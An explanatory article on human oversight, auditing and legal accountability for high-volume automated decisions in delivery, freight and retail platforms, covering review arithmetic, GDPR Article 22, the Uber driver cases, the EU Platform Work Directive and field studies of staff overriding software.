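# Human oversight and auditing of high-volume automated decisions in logistics and on platforms

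## The decisions and the arithmetic of checking them

Human oversight of automated decisions means people supervising the choices that software makes and carries out. Delivery, ride-hailing, freight, retail and marketplace companies now let software make many of their daily decisions, such as how many units to order, which courier gets which meal, how much a trip pays and whether a seller's page stays online. Most of these decisions are small, but a few take away someone's livelihood. Some of the software uses conventional optimisation, which searches for the cheapest plan under fixed rules, and some uses machine learning, which derives its rules from past data. Newer software includes agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps by operating other software.

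Much of what these systems produce is prediction or recommendation rather than decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A forecast that a shop will sell forty umbrellas next week is a prediction. "Order forty" on a planner's screen is a recommendation. If the software sends the order to the supplier without needing anyone's approval, that is an automated decision, and it matters who could have stopped it and who is responsible if forty was the wrong number.

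### Five kinds of decision

Replenishment means deciding how much stock to buy and where to put it. According to Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, the company's own account, managers saw by 2011 that people with spreadsheets could not keep up with the range of products. Engineers wrote algorithms to do the buying, one product category at a time, and tested them for several months in randomised trials, with algorithms managing some products and staff managing others in the old way. Staff could override the algorithms but rarely did. Around 2014 Amazon made whole categories fully automatic, and it reports better in-stock rates and lower costs, without giving figures. A wrong order leaves a shelf empty or a warehouse full. The next order can usually correct part of the damage, but by then the supplier has reacted to the mistaken one. Such reactions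 start the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass up a supply chain.

Dispatch means deciding which driver carries which orders, by what route, and how long to wait for more orders to bundle. If an assignment is bad, the courier takes a detour and the customer's lunch arrives cold. *When to Match* (2026) models the problem using records from a food-delivery platform in Shanghai. Every minute, the model either holds the waiting orders for another minute or sends them out, giving each driver a set of addresses. In the data behind *Potential-Based Greedy Matching for Dynamic Delivery Pooling* (2025), about 200 orders a minute come in between noon and one o'clock, and the platform first offers an order to a driver about four minutes after the customer places it.

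Dave Bozeman, chief executive of the freight broker C.H. Robinson, claimed in Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026) that an AI agent answers every request for a price in 31 seconds, whereas employees had answered about 60% of them and taken up to 20 minutes. The broker loses money on a load if the quote is too low, and if it is too high, the customer goes elsewhere and the broker may never learn why. Setting a worker's pay is the same kind of calculation. A hypothetical courier might be paid by estimated distance, using a map that still shows a closed bridge as open. If this underpays her by thirty cents a trip, she loses about $900 over a fifty-week year at sixty trips a week.

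The remaining two kinds of decision affect someone's access to the market, and these examples are also invented. A marketplace's software removes a small shop's listing for a child seat because the photograph resembles a recalled model. Sales stop within minutes, and the listing may rank lower in search results after it returns. A delivery platform's software suspends a courier on a Friday evening because his selfie, taken in bad light, does not match the photograph on file. He loses the weekend's earnings even if somebody restores his account on Monday.

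The table compares the five. Its entries are rough judgements about typical cases and would not hold for every company.

| Decision | Usual cost of an error | Can the company undo it? | Time available for a check | Can the affected person notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replenishment | Surplus stock or an empty shelf | In part, with the next order | Hours to days | A planner can, often weeks later; a shopper sees only the gap |
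| Dispatch and routing | A detour, a late delivery | Hardly, once the courier has left | Seconds to minutes | The customer notices lateness; a courier passed over for a job sees nothing |
| Pricing and pay | Cents on a trip, hundreds of dollars on a freight load | Yes, by refund or back pay | Seconds | Only with something to compare the amount against |
| Restriction of a listing or seller | Days of sales, sometimes a small firm's income | Access yes, lost sales no | Hours to days, unless the product is dangerous | Yes, though perhaps not the reason |
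| Suspension of a worker's account | The worker's income | Access yes, lost earnings only by compensation | Hours to days, unless someone is at risk | At once, though perhaps not the evidence |

Fortunately, the decisions where a person's judgement is worth most tend to leave time for it. A platform can wait a day before it suspends a courier on suspicion of fraud, whereas an order of soup has to go out right away. Pay errors are small and the company could easily repay them, but they are hard to find through complaints, because the courier with the closed bridge has no reason to complain about a sum that looks plausible.

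### How much already runs without people

Most figures on scale come from companies with a commercial interest. Amazon claims to forecast demand for more than 400 million products each day, and AWS, its cloud-computing arm, attributes "billions of strategy decisions" to the same forecasting system without defining the term. An Amazon vice-president quoted by Amazon Science gave figures of millions of delivery promises a second and billions of order plans a day. Those numbers presumably include many recalculations for the same parcel. They show the order of magnitude of the computation but are a poor guide to how many separate choices reach a customer.

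C.H. Robinson (2026) claims that its technology is "autonomously handling 92% of 4PL shipments", from creating the order to paying the carrier. In 4PL, or fourth-party logistics, one company runs a client's whole transport operation and hires the carriers. The percentage therefore covers only the managed part of the business, not all 37 million shipments the company handles each year. The company does not say in the announcement whether a shipment still counts as autonomous if an employee has intervened once. Computer Weekly's *Tracking AI in the supply chain* repeats the figure but also reports the view of Thomas O'Connor, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, that AI is at the "peak of inflated expectations". C.H. Robinson also claims that the system will repair itself "without an alert or a human noticing a problem first", which may matter more for oversight because nobody would then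 ask whether the repair was right.

Surveys put the spread of agents much lower. The consultancy Capgemini surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries about their supply chains in 2026. According to a summary in the trade magazine MH&L, 22% of organisations had piloted or implemented AI agents, up from 16% a year earlier, while the share expecting a fully automated supply chain within three to five years fell from 37% to 25%. "Piloted or implemented" covers both a six-week trial and a system in daily use. The previous year's edition, Capgemini Research Institute (2025), drew on companies with revenue above $1 billion in consumer products, retail, manufacturing and life sciences, a group that does not obviously include delivery apps or freight brokers. Agents are also only the newest form of automation, and a retailer without them may have automated its ordering years ago.

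In the same 2026 survey, 84% of respondents said that people must keep the authority to validate AI-generated decisions. Validating every decision takes much more work than keeping the authority to do so.

### In, on and over the loop

Practitioners describe where a person stands relative to the "loop" in which a system observes, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect, as when an order waits until a planner presses "approve". With a human on the loop, a person watches the running system and can step in, but decisions take effect without them. With a human over the loop, a person sets goals, rules and limits and reviews results in aggregate, for instance by capping what the software may spend in a week and reading the stock-out figures afterwards. Amazon's trials, as described, appear to have had people on the loop. After 2014, people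 working on the fully automatic categories were over the loop.

Companies mix these positions. David Vallejo, head of digital supply chain at the software company SAP, told TechTarget that businesses want a human in the loop when a decision involves several companies and affects commitments to customers. Even then, he said, the person mostly approves and seldom does the work by hand, while many lower-impact decisions can run "lights out", with nobody involved. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) gives people two jobs, building the governed context in which agents operate and validating critical decisions. Under the definitions above, the first job is mostly over the loop and the second is in it. Metzger also works for SAP, which sells such systems, so both statements are better evidence of how a vendor wants customers to divide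 the work than of how customers actually divide it.

The three terms describe a person's position in a process but leave open whether that person can do anything useful there. Legal tests of human involvement try to establish this. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to a process does not in itself improve outcomes.

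### Oversight, audit and accountability

For the EDPS, human oversight means that at least one person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. An audit is a structured check of decisions or of a system against a stated standard, with a reported result. Unlike oversight, it does not include the power to intervene. Accountability means that somebody has to answer for what happened, with consequences if the answer is bad.

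The case of the courier with the badly lit selfie shows how oversight, auditing and accountability differ. A shift manager who can look at the two photographs and restore his account exercises oversight. An analyst who draws 500 of last month's suspensions, compares each with the company's written rules and reports that 40 broke them has carried out an audit, but the audit itself does not reinstate any of the 40 couriers. If the company must then explain itself to a court or a regulator and pay the couriers for lost shifts, it is accountable. A company can have both the manager and the analyst without being accountable to anyone. It can also put the blame in the wrong place, for example on a shift manager who had twenty seconds to consider a suspension. EDPS cautions against using a human presence to deflect responsibility in this way.

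### A platform with five million decisions a day

The running example is an invented delivery platform that makes 5 million automated decisions a day, of which 0.2%, or 10,000, are wrong. That volume is modest for the industry. DoorDash, an American delivery company, handled 776 million orders between July and September 2025, according to The Independent's *DoorDash reports more orders than expected in third quarter*, or about 8.4 million a day. A single order can involve decisions about price, dispatch and courier pay.

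If the platform had a person review every decision for two minutes, it would need 10 million minutes, or 166,667 hours, of review each day. That would take about 20,800 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks, or about 29,000 if each worked five days a week. Each reviewer would check 240 decisions per shift and encounter a wrong one roughly every two shifts.

Two minutes may be too long or too short for a review, depending on the decision. It is too long for a dispatch. At the 200 orders a minute in the lunchtime data above, 400 people would have to be reviewing at once, and the wait before the first offer to a driver would grow from four minutes to six. C.H. Robinson's 31-second quotes would take nearly five times as long. Two minutes is far too short for replenishment. When a seller asks Amazon why its stock levels have changed, an answer can take hundreds of person-hours, according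 to a vice-president's estimate in Amazon Science's account.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and when errors are rare, they can wrongly reverse more decisions than they correct. If very good reviewers caught 90% of the 10,000 wrong decisions made each day and wrongly reversed only 1% of the 4,990,000 right ones, they would fix 9,000 errors and introduce 49,900 new ones.

Reviewing only high-stakes decisions can miss most of the financial loss. Suppose 10 of the day's 10,000 errors are wrongful suspensions that cost a courier $1,000 each, and the other 9,990 are detours, late meals and short payments that cost $3 each. The suspensions cost $10,000 in total and the small errors $29,970. A company that prevented only the suspensions would leave three-quarters of the loss untouched, or nearly $11 million a year. This calculation counts every dollar equally, however, and a courier who can't pay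 his rent could reasonably object to having his loss weighed against late meals. Both kinds of error need attention, but not the same kind, because no company will pay a person to spend two minutes on each case to save $3 once in every 500.

Errors often share a cause, such as a stale map or a faulty update, although the example has so far treated them as random. Errors with a shared cause do more harm than the same number of independent ones. Suppose each of the 10,000 errors sends one courier too many or one too few to a district. If the errors are independent, the surpluses and shortages largely cancel, and the net imbalance is typically about the square root of 10,000, or 100 couriers. If one fault pushes every error the same way, the imbalance is 10,000 couriers. In general, *n* independent errors of size *s* add up to about *s*√*n*, while *n* errors with a common cause and direction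 add up to *sn*.

Wrongful suspensions never cancel each other out, but a shared cause still makes them worse because they happen all at once. A support desk that can reopen ten accounts a day can't cope with 3,000 wrongful suspensions on the morning after a bad update to the face-matching software. An average error rate doesn't show whether errors are clustered in this way. At five million decisions a day, a rate of 0.2% over fifty days could mean 10,000 errors every day, or 500,000 on one day and none on the rest.

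A single repair can fix all the errors that share a cause, provided somebody sees the pattern. Abishek Gupta, a director in Amazon's supply-chain technology division, told Inside Retail (2025) that forecasts for clear backpacks kept going wrong all over the United States. The model had not accounted for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, which caused a surge in demand for bags that stadiums would allow in. A reviewer with two minutes to check one warehouse's order would have seen a slightly odd quantity for a backpack, but not the national pattern.

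## When a person's involvement in a decision is real

Human intervention in a decision is meaningful only if the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change it, and if there is a real chance that she will. A company can give a reviewer the final say on every decision without meeting these conditions. For example, a hypothetical reviewer who approves 300 courier suspensions a day for a delivery platform might not have enough time to assess each one.

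A reviewer who handles 300 cases in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. That is enough time to compare two photographs, but not to reconstruct a disputed trip from location records, read the courier's message and ring the restaurant. More time would not help if her screen showed only a name, a fraud score of 0.91 and a button, because she could not tell a courier who faked a delivery from one whose phone lost its signal in a tunnel. She also needs to know how couriers work. At a certain shopping centre, for example, they may always wait at a loading dock 200 metres from the restaurant, which looks like fraud on a map.

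A reviewer has little real authority if she must ask a supervisor before refusing a suspension but not before approving one, or if her bonus depends on the number of cases she closes. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority in 2025 requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when a case warrants it.

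A company can measure how likely its reviewer is to change the outcome, but the result is easy to misread. She sees 6,000 suspensions in twenty working days. If 3% are wrong, that is 180 errors, and she would refuse about 18 suspensions even if she caught only one error in ten. A month without any refusals suggests either that she catches almost nothing or that the software is much better than assumed. The company could find out which by slipping in 50 suspensions it knows to be wrong. If she approves all 50, her involvement does not change the outcomes.

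### The click that changes nothing

The reviewer oversees a suspension only if the result depends on what she finds in the case. No suspension takes effect until she clicks, but that isn't enough to make her click oversight, since the server's power supply is also necessary for every suspension. Suppose the software flags one courier who rented his account to a stranger and another whose phone lost its signal. If she approves both after the same glance, both lose their access, just as they would if a script waited 96 seconds and clicked "approve".

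The reviewer's presence may still have some value. She might balk if 3,000 suspensions arrived in one morning, and engineers may write more careful rules when they know a colleague has to sign. Both benefits depend on her being willing and able to refuse. If she isn't, the company gains someone to name as the decision-maker and possibly a legal advantage, because the EU's main rule on automated decisions covers only those with no real human involvement.

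### Article 22 of the GDPR

That rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Metikoš (2023), a legal scholar in Amsterdam, describes it as a prohibition, so a driver does not have to object before it applies. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A survey by the Dutch authority, which PPC Land also reports, found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for a human.

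If any click counted as human involvement, companies could easily avoid the rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Guidance from European regulators closes this loophole, at least on paper, by ruling out merely symbolic intervention, as the Dutch law blog Zwenneblog (2022) points out. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it further in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it. A fraud score that a reviewer approves without looking further seems open to the same argument, although the Schufa case concerned two separate companies.

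Article 22 may change under the "digital omnibus", a bill the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend several digital laws at once. According to PPC Land, the bill would turn the article into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would state that a company may decide by software alone even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), an association of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have had doubts too, since EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text did not include the change.

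The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament has settled its own position. The omnibus had therefore not changed Article 22 by late October 2026, and a company planning for the Commission's version would be relying on a text that might not become law.

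### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam courts

The best-known tests of Article 22 on platforms come from Amsterdam, where drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Accounts of these cases disagree on whether Uber's human checks were meaningful, mainly because different courts decided different cases.

On 24 February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court declared that Uber had dismissed six drivers, five British and one Dutch, by solely automated decisions. It ordered Uber to take them back and pay more than €100,000 in compensation. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) dates the order to 14 April, but the judgment that Zwenneblog quotes is dated 24 February. UNLEASH's *HR tech gone wrong* (2021) reports that Uber had not contested the case. In a default judgment the court does not weigh competing accounts of the facts,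 so the ruling is poor evidence of how Uber's reviewers worked.

The same court ruled on 11 March 2021 in a contested case about four other drivers, and this time Uber won on the question of human involvement. Uber explained that software produced fraud signals, which a specialist team then investigated. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *March 2021*, two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The law firm De Clercq reports that the court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention.

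The court issued two more judgments that day. In the first, about access to data, it found that Uber's automated matching of drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough to fall under Article 22, according to De Clercq. The other went partly against Ola. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, read it as the first ruling in which a court recognised a GDPR right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. The court ordered Ola to explain a decision the court had found to be fully automated. UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021) describes a wider duty on Ola to disclose the data behind suspensions and wage penalties.

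The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of the deactivations, holding that Uber had not shown its checks in Kraków to be more than symbolic. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that nobody had been in personal contact with the drivers. The court's finding covered three of the four drivers. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the court did not find that Uber had wrongly refused the fourth driver's request.

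The district court found the checks meaningful in March 2021, but the Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that Uber had not proved this. The appeal ruling is the one to rely on for these drivers, though it is narrower than some headlines suggest because it does not establish that the reviewers did no real work. It still sets a demanding standard for other companies. Requiring two employees to agree adds little if both look at the same score for a minute. A company that wants to show more than that will need records of what its reviewers looked at and how often they refused to approve a decision.

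The drivers had asked for information and won it, but they did not get their jobs back. If a decision falls under Article 22, the company must explain the logic behind it. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the judges would not accept trade secrets as a reason for withholding what a driver needs to understand the decision. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied in the cases of two drivers, from Portugal and the United Kingdom, and ordered penalty payments of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day.

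### A suspension with nobody involved

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case concerned suspensions between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that no person had been involved in them, so it did not have to judge the quality of any human review. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the decision covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

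Uber is appealing against the fine. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports Uber's defence that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. The regulator and the company disagree about the facts of the low-rating cases. For the temporary fraud suspensions, they seem to disagree mainly about how much a short loss of income matters, and it would matter a good deal to the courier who lost a weekend's work because of a badly lit selfie.

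The company also calls the fine disproportionate because low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. That may be a fair point about the size of the fine, but with so few cases, Uber could have had a person spend an hour reviewing each one. This would have taken 126 hours that year, or about three working weeks. Uber's figure leaves out temporary fraud suspensions, however, which may have been far more numerous.

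### The Platform Work Directive

Under Article 22, judges have to work out afterwards whether a human was really involved. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, specifies in advance what platforms must provide. It applies to companies, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, that use automated systems to organise people's work. Most of its rules on software also protect self-employed couriers.

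Article 9 requires a platform to tell its couriers which kinds of decision its systems take or support, which data and main parameters they use, how important each parameter is, and on what grounds the platform may suspend an account or refuse payment. Couriers get a concise version by their first working day and can ask for a detailed one. This also helps reviewers, who need written grounds to check a suspension against.

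Article 10 requires the platform to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved, how individual decisions affect the people who work through it. The platform must employ enough staff for this and for day-to-day oversight, with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and it may not punish them for doing so. The law would protect an employee whose manager objected that she had refused forty suspensions in a week. If an evaluation finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent more of them, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

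The fifth paragraph of Article 10 is the strictest. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this paragraph makes no exception for contracts or consent. It does not specify what "taken by a human being" means, so a platform would presumably argue first that the invented reviewer with her 96 seconds meets the requirement. A court would have good grounds to reject that argument, because the same article requires competent staff with the power to override decisions, which would be pointless if a reflexive click were enough.

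Article 11 entitles the courier to an explanation of any decision that the automated system took or supported, and to a contact person he can discuss it with. For a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give him written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If he asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated reply. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The courier suspended on a Friday evening would get his reasons the same day, but he could lose two more weekends of work if the platform took the full two weeks to reply.

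The deadlines also fit together badly. The platform has two weeks from the courier's request to reply, but the two weeks for correcting an unlawful decision seem to run from the decision. A courier who asks for a review on the tenth day may therefore get an answer on the twenty-fourth, ten days after the platform should have corrected the mistake.

Article 11 excludes anyone who counts as a "business user" under an older EU regulation on fairness between platforms and the firms that sell through them. That regulation's own review rules apply to business users instead, and some self-employed couriers may be among them. The omnibus would repeal parts of the older regulation, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026), so these couriers' right to a review depends partly on which parts remain in force.

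The directive works through national laws, which member states must adopt by 2 December 2026. If a country misses that deadline, a courier there generally cannot enforce Article 10 against a private company in court, and the GDPR remains the courier's main protection. National laws may also differ on what the reviewer has to do, because the directive leaves much of that open.

### Designing systems that people can oversee

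Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. A fraud score without reasons would be hard to defend under this article because it gives the overseer nothing to interpret.

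High-risk uses include AI that makes decisions about dismissal, monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the May 2026 deal to postpone the duties, and the EU adopted this part of the omnibus in June. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for AI in employment and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Platforms in the EU will therefore have to put a human in charge of suspensions about a year before the makers of their software have to design it for that person's use.

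### What the rules leave out

All these laws protect individuals, and most of the five million decisions in the running example do not affect any individual enough for the laws to apply. If software orders four hundred umbrellas instead of forty, the shop loses money, but nobody has a legal right to a human reviewer. A freight company that receives an inflated quote has no such right either. The table shows how the rules probably apply to typical cases.

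| Decision | GDPR Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock order | No | No | No |
| Parcel route | Rarely | Only if it significantly affects the courier | Rarely |
| Offer of a job to a courier | Disputed | Information and explanation, but no human decision | If it depends on the courier's behaviour or traits |
| Courier's pay for a trip | Disputed | The same, plus written reasons if the platform refuses to pay | Probably |
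| Freight quote to a company | No | No | No |
| Removal of a shop's listing | Only if the seller is an individual and the effect is significant | No | Rarely |
| Suspension of a courier | Yes, if no person is meaningfully involved | A human must decide | Usually, if the software counts as AI |

A marketplace seller who loses a listing has to rely mainly on other rules, above all the complaint procedures of the EU's Digital Services Act.

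The disputed entries matter most for high-volume decisions. A single job offer or fare is small, but together they determine what a driver earns. In 2021 the district court took the view that automated matching did not affect drivers significantly. The Court of Appeal rejected that view in April 2023, largely siding with the drivers in an appeal that, according to WageIndicator, covered matching, fares set in advance and average ratings. That dispute was still about information. In 2026 the foundation WIE International went further with a collective claim, arguing that Uber breaches the prohibition itself whenever software sets a driver's pay for a ride or decides who gets it.

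If the foundation wins, Uber could not simply add a human reviewer, because nobody has time to review a ride offer while the passenger waits. It would have to rely on one of the exceptions, most likely that automation is necessary for the contract, and let drivers contest the results. If the foundation loses, a driver whom the software underpays by thirty cents a trip will have a right to an explanation, but can use it only after noticing the underpayment.

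### Can a person decide every suspension?

Suppose the example platform suspends 300 couriers a day, ten of them wrongly, and each wrongful suspension costs the courier $1,000. Spending twenty minutes on each case would take 100 hours a day, or about 18 full-time reviewers to cover a seven-day week. At $40 an hour, the review would cost $4,000 a day, less than a tenth of a cent for each of the platform's five million decisions. It would be worth its cost if it prevented four of the ten wrongful suspensions. But the company pays the reviewers, while the couriers bear most of the losses. Left to itself, the company has good reason to prefer one reviewer handling all 300 cases for $320 a day.

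Reviewers' mistakes are also less of a problem here than they would be if people reviewed all decisions. If, as assumed earlier, reviewers catch 90% of wrong decisions and wrongly reverse 1% of right ones, they would clear nine innocent couriers and about three guilty ones a day. At those rates, review corrects more decisions than it wrongly reverses when more than about 1.1% of decisions are wrong, and in this example 3.3% of suspensions are. Real reviewers may do much worse, and it would take experiments to find out.

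Companies have a serious argument that waiting for a human decision can be too slow. A stranger who has rented a courier's account may be on his way to somebody's flat. The directive recognises that people rent accounts and requires platforms to verify identities reliably. But its rule on human decisions also covers temporary suspensions, so software cannot lock an account while it awaits human review. A platform would need someone on duty at all hours for urgent cases. Covering those 168 hours a week takes just over four full-time employees, a negligible expense for Uber but potentially a heavy burden for a courier company in a single town.

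Waiting for a person does limit the harm from software errors, though. If a bad update flags 3,000 innocent couriers but a human has to decide first, the couriers keep working and the unusually long queue makes the error easy to notice. The platform would still need a way to find the few dangerous accounts in that queue.

Whether the rule can work may depend most on what "restrict" means. A recital in the directive, part of the introductory text that guides its interpretation, describes a restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including access to assignments. Many platforms might offer fewer jobs to couriers who often decline them. If each such reduction needed a human decision and the example platform made 20,000 a day, it would need more than 800 reviewers on every shift, at twenty minutes per decision. A company would not hire that many people. It would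 either stop reducing offers automatically or hire a few people to click "approve".

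## What happens when people can override the system

Companies let staff override software because they expect experienced people to catch its mistakes. A company can test this expectation by applying the overrides in some shops and ignoring them in others. An American retailer of replacement car parts ran such a test for twelve months on more than 30,000 products.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial at a car parts retailer. The retailer's software forecast demand for each part in each store from car registrations, weather and product histories, and recommended removing parts that did not justify their shelf space. The buyers who choose the stock rejected more than half of these recommendations. In a random selection of stores, the company overruled the buyers and followed the software. The stores that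 followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* reports that the buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for parts in the growth stage, meaning parts new to the market. Their overrides lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority of the range. If new parts would have brought in a tenth of the profit under the software alone, the buyers would have added 2.3% to total profit on new parts and lost about 8.1% on the rest. The company would have made more profit by accepting overrides only on new parts than by following the software alone or accepting overrides on all parts, as it did.

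New parts have no sales history for software to learn from. While a car is under warranty, dealerships handle its replacement parts and buy them from the manufacturers, so an outside retailer sees little of the demand. The retailer's buyers hear what dealers are ordering from their contacts at the manufacturers. The researchers learned of these conversations in interviews, but the trial did not test whether the conversations caused the gain. The software may instead forecast so badly without past sales that an experienced buyer's guess is more accurate.

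### What people in a store or depot know

Much of the information that software lacks is ordinary. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), Van Donselaar and colleagues analysed orders, shipments and till data for 19,417 combinations of item and store in five supermarkets of one chain. The managers regularly moved orders that the system had planned for peak days to earlier, quieter days. The system did not account for the work of unloading and shelving the goods. The results suggest that the managers improved on the system by allowing for this work and for the extra sales that fuller shelves can bring. Because the study analysed existing records, it is weaker evidence than the car-parts trial.

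The researchers then used the managers' changes to build a correction to the automated advice. The corrected advice spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same average stock. If staff keep making the same sensible override, the company should probably change the software, because one change reaches every store.

Overrides are the right tool for knowledge that stops being useful before anyone can add it to the system. Suppose a dispatcher knows that today's relief driver has never reversed a lorry into the yard. The shift would be over by the time anyone had entered that into a database, so she should be able to override the system. An override is a poor tool for lasting problems, such as a loading bay that floods in heavy rain, because an engineer can add these to the system once.

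Packers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages, according to *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*. Some packers had spotted a better way to fill the box. Others found the prescribed arrangement too fiddly, or couldn't manage it, and took a larger box. Overall, the departures slowed packing. The researchers wrote a new algorithm that predicted which packages would end up in a larger box and prescribed one from the start, without first determining whether each packer had been right. In a two-week randomised trial with 757 workers, departures on those packages fell from about 30% to about 24%, and packing them took 4.5% less time.

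The size of an override may also hint at the reason for it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) cites work by Fildes and colleagues from 2009 in which departures from the system helped only when they were large. A planner who doubles a forecast has probably heard something relevant, perhaps about a promotion, while one who adds 3% may just want to have changed something. The paper also cites a study in a different setting where only small departures helped, so a company would have to check which pattern holds for its own staff.

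### Habit, workload and pressure

Most of the overrides in another car-parts study were probably mistakes. Four accounting researchers describe the study in FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, and the retailer may be the same one. In one product category, its managers overrode the software's choice of parts for each store about 48% of the time. The researchers estimate that 38% of all decisions were overrides the managers likely shouldn't have made. In about another 10% of decisions, the managers accepted a recommendation they could possibly have improved.

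The managers were right to override the software in the remaining 10% or so of decisions. So the software was wrong in about 20% of cases, and the managers corrected half of those. They also overrode nearly half of its correct recommendations. At these rates, people correct more decisions than they spoil only if the software is wrong almost half the time. The threshold was about 1.1% for the imagined reviewers in the earlier examples. Reviewers of suspensions might do far better than these managers, since comparing two photographs of a courier is easier than predicting sales of a brake pad, but a company shouldn't assume so without measuring it.

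The managers had some sense of when to override the model. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and nearly 6% higher for parts with volatile demand than for parts with steady demand. The researchers found that the managers' judgement could improve on the model in such cases. But a 10% rise in the odds would take an override rate of 48% to only about 50%, so the managers intervened almost as often where they had little to add.

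Managers made some overrides to satisfy the owners of independent stores. The retailer stocked these stores as well as its own, and their owners were careful with cash and suspected that the software was a sales ploy. Managers overrode the software about equally often for both kinds of store, but 37% of the overrides for independent stores were downward, typically leaving out a part that the software had recommended, compared with 7% for the company's own stores. These decisions tended to be worse, though managers who gave in to store owners may have known that the parts would sell.

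Habit seems to have been the main problem at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven clearance sales in which software recommended prices to maximize revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Each country's manager could still set a different price, and many did. In winter 2010, managers followed 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries. Managers often cut a price when the software recommended leaving it unchanged.

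Before the software arrived, managers had marked down whatever looked likely to be left over at the end of the sale. Their screens still displayed the stock figures prominently after it was introduced. Selling everything can bring in less money, even though it feels like success. A shop with a hundred coats left takes €2,000 if it sells them all at €20, but €2,400 if it sells eighty at €30. The managers' bonuses rose with revenue, so badly designed incentives do not explain their behaviour. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who more often departed from the advice earned less revenue. This is only a correlation, and managers with poor sales may also have been more tempted to cut prices.

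Workload seemed to have opposite effects on the two groups of managers. For each additional price category within a product group, managers in Zara's own-store countries were 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from a recommendation. Franchise managers were slightly less likely to do so, although the evidence for this is weak. An overloaded person may fall back on an old rule of thumb or accept whatever the system recommends, and a company can't safely assume either.

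Zara later changed the screens to show each manager's revenue result so far, which had no clear effect. When the company added the manager's own result from the same week a year earlier, adherence in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the own-store countries. Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised test. Higher adherence is also desirable only while the recommendations are good, and the new display may make managers more likely to accept bad prices too.

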